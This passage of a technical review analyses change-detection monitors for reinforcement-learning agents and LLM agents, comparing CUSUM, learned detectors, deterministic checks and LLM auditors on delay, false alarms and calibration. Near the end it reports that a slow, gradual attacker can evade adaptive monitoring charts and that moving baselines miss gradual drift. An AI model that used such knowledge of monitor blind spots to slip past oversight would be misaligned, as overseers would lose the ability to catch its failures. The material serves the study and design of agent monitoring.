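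The scores themselves were better than these results suggest. Their AUROC, the probability that a random score from after the change is higher than a random normal one, was 92% to 96% for sensor faults and 77% to 83% for changed physics. The AUROC is only 76% in the Gaussian example, where CUSUM can still reach an average run length (ARL) of 50,000 steps with a delay of less than 20. The many false alarms therefore probably came from a threshold that was too low, or from prediction errors that were correlated or rose during normal episodes. Danesh and Fern report only one threshold and one reference value, although the number of sensor readings ranges from 4 in Cartpole to 28 for the four-legged robot. They expected tuning CUSUM to help somewhat, but thought fundamentally different approaches would be necessary.

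Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one made slow sensor drift easier to distinguish from normal operation, because small errors had time to grow. Overall, however, it lengthened the detection delay by roughly the number of steps predicted and did not reduce false alarms.

### Changes that a single step does not reveal

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that most benchmarks used disturbances that a detector could find by looking at each step separately. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, causes similar errors in successive images. In their new tests, each episode starts with noise that the policy has learned to cope with. At a random step, the noise becomes correlated over time but keeps the same strength.

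DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, calculates hundreds of statistics from each sensor's readings over the last ten steps. It scores them with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separate unusual data points from the rest in fewer splits than ordinary ones. DEXTER+C adds CUSUM. The researchers added the same CUSUM rule to PEDM, the one-step prediction detector from the lander example, to make PEDM+C. DEXTER+C and PEDM+C accumulate evidence in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of their scores.

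The table shows some of the results. Reacher is a simulated robot arm.

| Change | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to detection, PEDM+C | Steps to detection, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: medium sensor noise becomes correlated | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133.0 | 13.1 |
| Cartpole: actions rescaled, minor | 0.59 | 0.76 | 153.1 | 44.8 |
| Cartpole: actions rescaled, severe | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 50.4 |
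| Cartpole: external force, severe | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 200.0 |
| Reacher: actions rescaled, severe | 0.95 | 0.69 | 196.6 | 53.3 |
| Reacher: external force, severe | 0.98 | 0.69 | 200.8 | 55.2 |

In Cartpole, the window helped with correlated noise and minor changes, while one-step prediction detected severe changes almost immediately. Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other.

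The Reacher results are harder to explain. PEDM's scores separated normal from altered operation almost perfectly, yet PEDM+C took nearly the whole episode to raise an alarm and was slower than DEXTER+C in four of the five severe tests. A detector with a good score can evidently still perform poorly if its rule or threshold is unsuitable, and the AUROC does not measure this.

DEXTER+C's detection times are also oddly uniform across minor and severe changes. In 16 of the 20 tests with rescaled actions, forces and similar changes, they lie between 42 and 56 steps. A detector that responds to the size of a change should detect severe ones sooner.

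As in the lander benchmark, the detection times include missed changes, which Nasvytis and colleagues enter as the maximum episode length of about 200 steps. The change comes at a random step, so on average only about 100 steps remain to detect it. To average 153 steps, PEDM+C must therefore have missed at least about 31% of the changes, and it could have missed up to about 77% if it detected the others immediately.

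The CUSUM rule subtracts only the mean normal score, so its sum lacks the downward drift that lets a standard CUSUM combine a long average run length (ARL) with fast detection.

Nasvytis and colleagues aim for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes and set the threshold from the highest value the sum reaches in each held-out episode. In the printed algorithm, the sum resets at zero during live detection but not during this calibration. The calibration therefore counts only rises above the starting value, while the live sum can also climb to the threshold from any later low point. For a sum without drift in a long episode, this roughly doubles the false alarm probability, from 1% to 2%. The effect is modest, but calibration should use exactly the same rule as the live detector to avoid it.

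### Two features instead of hundreds

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per sensor reading with two. One is the average over a window of ten steps, and the other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest of the window. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM.

In twelve tests with correlated sensor noise, DEEDEE's AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in six, equal in one and lower in five. When the noise affected the environment's state instead of the sensors, DEEDEE's was higher in ten of twelve tests. In Aljaafari and colleagues' table, DEEDEE also beat PEDM in every sensor test except the one with strong noise on Reacher, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82, though they write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all twelve. PEDM was also far better at detecting four of five severe changes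 to Reacher's physics and actions, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE.

Aljaafari and colleagues wonder why DEEDEE detects correlated noise although neither of its features measures correlation directly. The window average probably explains this. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the average of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, as in the noise that Nasvytis and colleagues use as an illustration, individual values vary as much as before, but the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.92, almost three times as high. Averages that would be rare under independent noise therefore become common.

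The DEEDEE paper describes a version with CUSUM, but its tests measure only AUROC and training time, not detection delay or false alarms. They show that a score requiring much less compute can separate normal from altered operation about as well as DEXTER's.

### Fifteen detectors and one alarm rate

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a larger comparison of fifteen detectors, including CUSUM and DEXTER. They tested the detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The main results cover four faults: noisy sensors, sensor dropouts, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. They chose five severity levels for each fault without looking at any detector's results.

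ACTI, a new detector, combines two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. ACTI calculates how much better one prediction fits than the other, compares the result with its normal value at the same step of an episode, and averages the deviations over 20 steps.

| Detector | Source of the score | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
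|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Forward and backward predictions, averaged | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| Forward error | Prediction by one network | 0.911 | 11.8 |
| PEDM | Closest of several sampled predictions | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | Features of a window | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | DEXTER's scores with CUSUM | 0.900 | 131.8 |
| CUSUM | Deviations of the sensor readings | 0.740 | 182.5 |

These results are weaker evidence against CUSUM than they appear, because the detector in the last row adds up how far each sensor reading is from its normal average instead of adding up prediction errors. During every normal landing, the lander's altitude is first above its average and then below it for many steps, so this sum can become large without a fault. The test shows that CUSUM needs a score whose average stays steady in normal operation, which the raw state does not provide.

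The delays of DEXTER and DEXTER+C are not directly comparable because Mittag and colleagues set their alarm thresholds differently. For every detector except DEXTER+C, the threshold allows alarms on 5% of normal steps, or about 25 steps in a 500-step episode. The threshold for DEXTER+C is based on the highest value in each normal episode, which usually makes it much stricter. This reduces the number of episodes with false alarms but also accounts for part of DEXTER+C's longer delay.

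Accumulating evidence across steps also helps little when the false alarm limit is 5% per step. In the Gaussian example with an ARL of 20 steps, CUSUM has an average delay of about 2.4 steps, compared with about 2.9 for the single-step rule.

A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps, and ten of the fifteen detectors were slower than that. One reason is that their alarms come in clusters with long gaps between them. Another is that a missed fault again counts as a delay equal to the number of steps left in the episode, here 333 or 667. Missing one fault in ten therefore adds between 33 and 67 steps to the average.

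The comparisons between versions of ACTI are more informative, because they change one part at a time:

- Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at medium severity, but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.
- Comparing each score with the normal value for that step of the episode, instead of one value for the whole episode, shortened the delay by 16 steps.
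- Including the agent's action in the predictions shortened the delay by six steps.
- Leaving out the backward prediction shortened the delay by two steps and had no significant effect on the AUROC.

Because of the last result, Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version with only the forward prediction, although the backward prediction was the paper's main idea. The second result gives the largest reduction in delay and shows the benefit of accounting for the rise in normal scores during an episode.

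The same rise can also make a detector look better than it is. If a test compares scores from before and after a fault in the same episode, it may count the normal rise as successful detection. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a matching episode without one. On the lander, this lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely above chance. Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues all compared scores within an episode, so some of their AUROC figures may be too high.

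### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Xu and colleagues tested a robot policy on placing a square nut on a peg and saw it drop the nut early, drop it late, tilt it in different directions or fail to pick it up. Because the failures varied, their system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. The robot repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions and carries out the first part, so the detector produces one score per plan.

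FAIL-Detect's most reliable score comes from a network that learns to turn observations into random noise with a standard normal distribution. The network maps familiar observations to points at typical distances from zero and tends to map unfamiliar ones farther away. The score is the squared distance from zero. FAIL-Detect compares each score separately with the conformal band described earlier and does not accumulate evidence.

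Xu and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with up to 2,000 runs per setting, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill), with at most 50 runs per setting. In some simulated runs, the camera suddenly moved 10 cm to imitate a bump. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that triggered an alarm and the share of successes that did not. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

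Even with these figures, the detector may have missed many failures. If it stayed within the intended limit of false alarms in 5% of successful runs, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that it caught 57% of the failures. About one run in ten failed in the nut task, so 44% of the alarms there would be false at those rates.

One of the rival methods, STAC, published in 2024, does accumulate evidence. At each planning step, it samples 256 plans and measures how much they differ from the previous plans for the same future moments. It adds up these differences over the run and compares the total with a constant threshold. In nearly all simulated settings, its alarms came later than the average time a successful run took to finish. Calculating its score took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's best score.

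A likely reason for the late alarms is that STAC, unlike CUSUM, doesn't subtract a reference value from each score. Suppose normal disagreement adds 1 per step over 100 steps, so the threshold has to be slightly above 100, say 110. If a failure at step 50 doubles the disagreement, the total takes another 30 steps to reach the threshold. Subtracting 1.5 from each score, and resetting the sum to zero whenever it goes negative, would make the sum fall before the failure and rise after it, so the threshold could be much lower if the scores were not too noisy.

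Xu and colleagues measure FAIL-Detect's detection times from the start of the run, so these times are not delays in the sense used here. An alarm at 20 seconds may come one second after the robot drops an object, or ten seconds before. The average detection time also isn't limited to failed runs, so early false alarms could make a detector look faster. In their illustrated examples, the score rises sharply when a nut slips from the gripper or a fold fails, and a single-step rule suits such abrupt events. Whether accumulating scores over time would help with gradual failures remains open, and they suggest that scores based on a longer history might improve detection.

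### How the agent's behaviour affects detection

Mittag and colleagues point out in their lander benchmark that an agent helps create its own future inputs, because each action affects the next state. The agent's policy therefore also determines how quickly evidence of a change accumulates, whereas a factory sensor usually has no influence on the products it measures.

In tasks with a fixed list of actions, for example, a stuck actuator sometimes makes the agent repeat its last action, while the log shows only the action the policy chose. If the policy would have repeated the action anyway, the step contains no evidence of the fault. If a fault affects only the main engine and the policy fires that engine on a tenth of its steps, the average step provides a tenth of the information it would if the engine fired constantly, so detection takes roughly ten times as long.

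Predictable policies can prevent a fair test. In their larger comparison, Mittag and colleagues excluded a fault tied to a particular action if any of five policies met its condition on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of normal steps. This rule excluded the fault for the lander and the four-legged robot. Predictability may also explain why including the action improved the AUROC by only 0.01. If a policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the action adds little information beyond the state.

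The size of an agent's movements also affects how quickly a fault is detected. Suppose a fault enlarges every movement by 30%, and the detector's normal prediction errors have a standard deviation equal to 30% of a brisk movement. When the agent moves briskly, the fault shifts the error by one standard deviation and provides 0.5 nats of evidence per step. When it moves half as far, the shift halves and the evidence falls to 0.125 nats per step. With an ARL of 50,000 steps and a CUSUM designed for the actual shift, detection takes about 18 steps with brisk movements and about 62 with gentle ones.

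An agent could therefore move briskly to make faults easier to detect, but this may reduce its reward. Suppose gentle movement earns 1 point per normal step and brisk movement earns 0.9. A mixed policy is to move gently while the CUSUM sum is below 2 nats of evidence for a change, and briskly otherwise, until the sum triggers an alarm. The next table compares the gentle, brisk and mixed policies at the same ARL, using a continuous approximation for the mixed policy.

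| Policy | Points per normal step | Steps to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 1.00 | 62 |
| Always brisk | 0.90 | 18 |
| Brisk only above 2 nats | 0.996 | 28 |

The mixed policy has little downside because the sum is above 2 nats on only about 4% of steps under normal conditions. It still gains most of the speed because the agent soon starts to collect evidence four times as fast after a fault.

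The best policy depends on how often faults occur. If the penalty is 2 points for each step with an undetected fault, always moving briskly saves 88 points per fault compared with always moving gently. But it loses 0.1 points on every normal step, so it is worthwhile only if a fault occurs at least once every 880 steps or so. The mixed policy saves 68 points per fault and is worthwhile even if faults are about 18,000 steps apart.

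This calculation assumes that the designer knows which movements reveal the fault. For an unknown fault, the agent might need to try several kinds of action. Probing also changes the states the agent visits, so the designer has to set the threshold using normal episodes that include probing. Otherwise the agent's own unusual movements may trigger false alarms.

### Switching models after an alarm

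An agent can keep acting after an alarm. Danesh and Fern describe a method that Rotman and colleagues published in 2020, in which an agent switches from its learned policy to a safe, simpler one when its decisions no longer seem reasonable. If the agent has experienced several sets of conditions, it can instead keep a prediction model and a policy for each and use change detection to choose between them.

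Suppose an agent controlling a lander has one model for normal engines and another for strong ones. Each model gives a probability for the next state, so CUSUM can add up the log-likelihood ratios directly. When the sum reaches the threshold, the agent switches to the other model and policy. The detector then runs with the two models swapped to detect a return to normal engines. Because both models are available, the designer doesn't have to guess the distribution of scores after the change, as long as the new conditions match one of the models.

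A false alarm is less serious here than one that ends the episode, because the agent uses the wrong policy only until the mistake is detected. Each false alarm therefore adds about as many steps with the wrong policy as a detection delay does. The table shows the total number of these steps for the Gaussian example, assuming that conditions change once every 2,000 steps and that a wrong switch takes as long to detect as a real change.

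| CUSUM threshold h | Steps to detect a change | False alarms per 2,000 steps | Steps with the wrong policy per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.1 | 32 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.04 | 19 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.002 | 24 |

The best threshold lies between the extremes, and it would be higher if switching hurt performance or were risky. If the new conditions match none of the stored models, the agent also has to recognise that and learn a new model. It then performs poorly for the detection delay plus the time needed to collect enough data, and a false alarm could make it spend that time relearning conditions it already knows.

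## Tests on language model agents

A detector for the lander receives values for the same eight variables at every step. A language model agent writes text, calls tools and reads the results, so a developer first has to decide what counts as a step and how to score it. A step may be a tool call with its result, a message, a turn in a conversation or a line of a worked solution. The score may come from the text, the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, the tool results, or the judgement of a second model that reads the run. A second model can consider the content, but using one adds a model call at every step.

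Runs in these tests are much shorter than a 500-step landing. Many last between ten and a hundred steps, so a detector has little time to accumulate evidence. The delays below are measured in steps.

### Prediction errors in three channels

In the August 2026 preprint *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey applied CUSUM to agents without using a second model. The method converts each step into 43 to 60 numbers, grouped into three channels. These describe the text, how improbable the model's tokens were, and the action, including which tool the agent called and whether the tool returned an error.

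For each channel, a small recurrent network predicts the next step's numbers. Its internal connections are random and fixed, so only the final layer needs fitting. Fitting it on healthy runs takes less than two seconds. The score is the square of the largest prediction error in the channel, relative to its usual size and averaged over several networks. Each channel has its own CUSUM, and the detector raises an alarm when the largest of the three sums exceeds a threshold. Dubey sets this threshold from the highest value in each healthy episode.

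Separate sums matter because the token channel has only four of the 43 numbers. If all four shift while the other 39 stay normal, an average over all 43 moves by less than a tenth of the shift. A fully trained recurrent network outperformed the random network when Dubey gave it the same separate sums, so most of the detector's advantage came from how it combined the scores, not from the network.

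The tests cover 2,823 episodes in 25 datasets, with three small local models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey puts the number of episodes with real tools at 770 in one place and at all 2,823 in another, so it is unclear how realistic most of them are. In most tests, the experimenter injected a failure at a known step. The share of failures detected varied widely across datasets:

| Injected failure | Share detected |
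|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| Garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

A loop changes what the agent does, but an agent that receives the wrong document may carry on as usual. Adding nine features that describe the content of tool results, such as how well a result matches the query, raised the detection of corrupted content from just under 30% to just under 60%.

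### Steps left after the failure begins

Dubey compared this detector with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a single step lies from the normal average, allowing for the usual variation. It has no memory of earlier steps. Across 1,002 episodes with injected failures, the CUSUM detector caught 64% and the distance 43%. The gap depended on how many steps remained after the failure began:

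| Steps left | Advantage of the CUSUM detector |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Sequential detection theory predicts this pattern, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of CUSUM because the prediction network also uses earlier steps. The long and short runs also came from different datasets. A better-controlled comparison changed only the model and kept the task, tools and planned failures the same. The detector caught 57% of failures by a Qwen agent and 38% by a Gemini agent. The Gemini runs typically ended four steps after the failure, compared with eight for Qwen. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left after the failure, the detection rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

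AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by teams of agents that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for *AgentForesight*, shows how much this limits detection. Dubey excluded runs of fewer than four steps, which left 771 failed runs, and 61% of those still ended within three steps of the decisive error.

With false alarms limited to 5% of healthy runs, the detector caught 4.8% of the failures, about what random alarms would achieve. It caught roughly half of the failures with at least nine steps left, but only 53 of the 771 failures had that many. Its AUROC for telling failed runs from healthy ones was 0.745, which looks respectable but is a poor guide to detection at a strict threshold.

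By a rough calculation, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a 12-step run requires an average run length (ARL) of about 230 steps, so an alarm needs about 5.4 nats of evidence. Collecting that evidence in three steps requires about 1.8 nats per score, which for Gaussian scores means a rise of nearly two standard deviations.

### A healthy baseline does not carry over

Dubey also calibrated the detector on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planned failures. It raised false alarms in 75% of the healthy Llama episodes, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the poor results came from using Qwen's normal behavior as the baseline, not from Llama runs being unusually hard to monitor.

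Natural failures were harder to detect than injected ones. Among 30 runs with no injected failure, 11 failed anyway. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and in three it invented a count. The detector caught one of the three invented counts and ranked the failed runs no higher than the healthy ones. A five-line program that checks whether the last step contains an answer caught all seven runs that stopped without one, with no false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to estimate rates precisely, but they are a reason not to rely on the results for injected failures alone.

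### Checks that need no threshold

The five-line program is a deterministic check, which applies a fixed rule and has no threshold to calibrate. Dubey wrote others for tasks in which the agent looks up figures and reports a total. One recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every required tool call. The results below compare the checks with the CUSUM detector on the same episodes. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's output is.

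| | Total check | CUSUM detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% (96% with the required-call check) | 54% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 healthy runs | 11 of 63 |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% (96% with the required-call check) | 40% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 healthy runs | 6 of 38 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the runs at temperature 0.2, so the first comparison favours the checks. In 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the required-call check, and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

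The larger limit is that the developer must know what a correct run looks like. An open-ended research task may have no total to recompute and no list of required calls. Both checks also happen after the agent has finished its answer, so they can stop a wrong total from reaching the user but can't prevent a harmful action halfway through the run.

A third check tests during the run whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy episodes. It caught 46% of corrupted contexts and 44% of loops, nearly always within one step, but none of the other injected failures.

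Such checks can miss errors that are correctly formatted. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor on 374 runs with corrupted but correctly formatted tool calls. The corrupted calls executed normally, so the monitor's first layer of rules fired on only 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without corruption.

Knowing which check failed also helps an agent correct its mistake. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, without giving the correct value. The agent then succeeded in 45% of them, compared with 16% when it simply tried again.

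### A second model that judges every step

*AgentForesight*, published in May, uses a language model as an auditor. After every step, the auditor reads the whole run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, and the first alarm counts. The auditor keeps no running sum, but it can weigh all the earlier steps together.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,272 runs of coding, mathematics and research tasks. A run counted as safe only if its answer was correct, every tool call was valid and a GPT-5.4 judge found every turn consistent with its goal. They inserted an error at a known step in many of the failed runs. For the rest, GPT-5.4 proposed the decisive step, and at least two of three further checks had to confirm it.

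They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on part of this collection and compared it with general models on held-out runs. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes 11.5 independent judgements per run, the average number of turns in the collection.

| Auditor | Safe runs with a false alarm | Decisive step identified in failed runs | Implied false alarm rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
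| AgentForesight-7B (trained) | 2.4% | 59.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.2% | 36.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 38.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 47.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 38.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.5% | 20.9% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 10.4% | 27.8% |

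Repeated judging makes a moderate error rate per step much more harmful. In a separate test, Dubey found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 5% of healthy cases. Over 11.5 independent judgements, that rate would produce a false alarm in 46% of safe runs.

Repetition cannot explain the differences between auditors, however, because they all judged the same runs step by step. The judgements are also not independent, since each prompt repeats nearly all of the previous one. The general models received instructions but no training or calibration for this task, and some may have flagged real mistakes that the agents later corrected. AgentForesight-7B was trained on runs labelled in the same way as the test runs. Its false alarm rate of 2.4% comes from four false alarms in 169 safe runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 6%. The external benchmark contains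 only failed runs, so it cannot show whether the low rate holds elsewhere.

Three of the four false alarms were on mathematics runs in which an agent briefly marked a correct answer as wrong and then corrected itself. In the example that Zhang and colleagues describe, the correction came one step later. Requiring two alarms in a row might have prevented such false alarms while delaying detection by one step, but the researchers did not test this.

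They also report that AgentForesight-7B was off by an average of 0.59 steps when it raised an alarm on a failed run. This average counts steps before and after the labelled error alike, so it does not measure detection delay. The auditor identified the exact step in more than half of the failures, in a collection where Dubey's detector caught about 5%. The test sets and measures differ, but a model that understands the content can evidently find strong evidence in a single step. The auditor takes about one second per judgement, while Dubey's detector takes less than a thousandth of a second.

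### One threshold against sequential tests

If the second model outputs a probability instead of a verdict, the developer can calibrate an alarm threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, workshop paper, July 2026) applies a single-step rule to the estimated probability that the output is safe or correct, with a threshold calibrated on whole labelled sequences. One version keeps the average false alarm rate within the budget, and a stricter one also guards against a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance.

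They compared both with two versions of E-valuator, which tracks a density ratio instead of the raw score. The tests used math solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single answers that a specially trained model checked token by token.

All the monitors kept false alarms within the budget except the E-valuator version that uses Ville's threshold, which exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. E-valuator caught the most failures on the harmful conversations, and the single threshold caught the most on the token-by-token checks.

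The single threshold caught wrong solutions after about half of the text, earlier than E-valuator did. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, which can make a more sensitive monitor look slower. Suppose one monitor catches 60% of failures, on average 40% of the way through. A second catches the same failures at the same points, plus another 20% of failures at 90% of the way through. The second monitor's average delay is 52.5%, although it never catches a failure later than the first does. This may partly explain why E-valuator was faster than its rivals in its own tests, which counted the steps in all unsuccessful attempts.

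The result is also only weak evidence against temporal aggregation, because the second model reads everything written so far at each step, so its score already combines earlier evidence. The delay is measured from the start of the text, not from the first error, and the test has no change point.

Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the second model's score with the lowest token probability in each step, which takes almost no computation. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor then caught around 50% of Mistral's wrong solutions, down from over 90%. *Learn then Bet* (November 2026) proposes building the false alarm limit and the detection rate into the monitor's training instead of only calibrating its score afterwards.

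### Twenty-turn averages in long conversations

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, a November study, Şenol (2026) looked for lasting drops in quality during 100-turn conversations, rather than the failures of individual runs described so far. In each turn, the user reports events such as deliveries to a warehouse and asks a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations.

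The monitor averages a quality measure over 20 turns and passes the averages to one of five detectors, including CUSUM and an exponentially weighted average. Şenol set the thresholds on conversations of constant difficulty, aiming for a false alarm in at most 5% of them. In the other conversations, the questions became harder or easier at scheduled turns, and an alarm within 33 turns of a change counted as a detection.

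The calibration failed because the models deteriorated even when the difficulty stayed constant. With the full conversation as context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The conversations meant to define normal operation therefore contained the failure to be detected. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% limit. With the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of scheduled changes.

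Measures that a deployed system could compute without knowing the correct answers did not reveal the drop in accuracy. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Its wrong answers were consistent, so a detector that looks for erratic answers would miss the drop.

Replacing the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state prevented the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. CUSUM on the accuracy averages still detected only 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. One reason is that the monitor had to fill its 20-turn window and then skipped the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version that applied CUSUM to single turns detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes, but for Llama it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations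 without a change.

Another reason is that one right or wrong answer contains little information. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, each answer supplies about 0.10 nats. A CUSUM designed for this change, with a 5% false alarm probability over 100 turns, would need roughly 40 turns on average to detect it, longer than the 33 Şenol allowed. Combining the answers from six conversations at each turn would cut that to about 10 turns.

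Şenol's simulations agree. With a starting accuracy of 80%, these were the smallest falls that the monitor detected within 33 turns at least 80% of the time:

| Conversations combined | Smallest fall detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 50 percentage points |
| 6 | 20 percentage points |
| 18 | 10 percentage points |

On the real conversations with summaries, combining conversations in groups of six revealed every scheduled pattern of change for both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two groups without a change, and one of these four groups had a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is essentially unknown. Combining conversations helps only if they change together, for example after a model update. It cannot identify one conversation that has gone wrong on its own.

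### The case for monitoring deployed models

In a June 2026 position paper without experiments, Xie argues that change detection should become a central tool for deployed language models. Tests before release cover a fixed set of conditions, but conditions may change after release. The question then becomes whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good.

In Xie's proposal, an alarm may lead to recalibration, human review, a fallback system or the suspension of a feature. It also casts doubt on any guarantee calibrated under the old conditions.

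The case for sequential change detection is strongest when monitoring a stream of interactions. A faulty model update affects thousands of conversations, so evidence can accumulate even if each score is weak, as it did when Şenol combined conversations. The case is weaker for a single run that ends three steps after its decisive error. Itkin extended Xie's argument to detecting the start of a hallucination within one answer, but the detectors caught only a minority of hallucinations.

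The purpose of the monitor also determines what counts as a false alarm. When Dubey moved a detector from Qwen to Llama, it raised alarms in 75% of healthy episodes. These alarms were errors if the goal was to detect failed tasks, but they would have been correct if the goal was to detect changes in the system, because the model was different. A developer who wants to detect both needs two detectors, or at least two thresholds.

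Another difficulty is that normal behaviour can change for good reasons. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchange answers to 50 questions, ten of them with answers that change over time. They summarised the group's behaviour as one number per step and raised an alarm when that number left its normal range. A range calculated once, from steps 100 to 300, led to repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Recalculating the range from the latest 200 steps avoided most of them.

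The moving range also made gradual changes harder to detect. From step 400, one agent began to give useless replies to some questions. The chart clearly detected the change when the rate of these replies reached its full level within 10 steps. When the rise took 800 steps, the group's behaviour stayed mostly within the moving range, while the other agents became less accurate. The average of the latest 200 steps lags about 100 steps behind, so during a steady change over 800 steps, the current value is never further from that average than about an eighth of the full change.

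Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough attacker can evade any adaptive chart of this kind, up to some limit on the total shift, and conjecture that the same tradeoff applies to every monitor. They also calculated their summary number from the whole recording, including later steps, so it was not fully online.

A developer could keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one and have a person review any lasting difference between them. The developer would still need to replace the fixed baseline after each intended change to the model or its tools. With a strict limit on false alarms, each replacement could require hundreds of new healthy runs.
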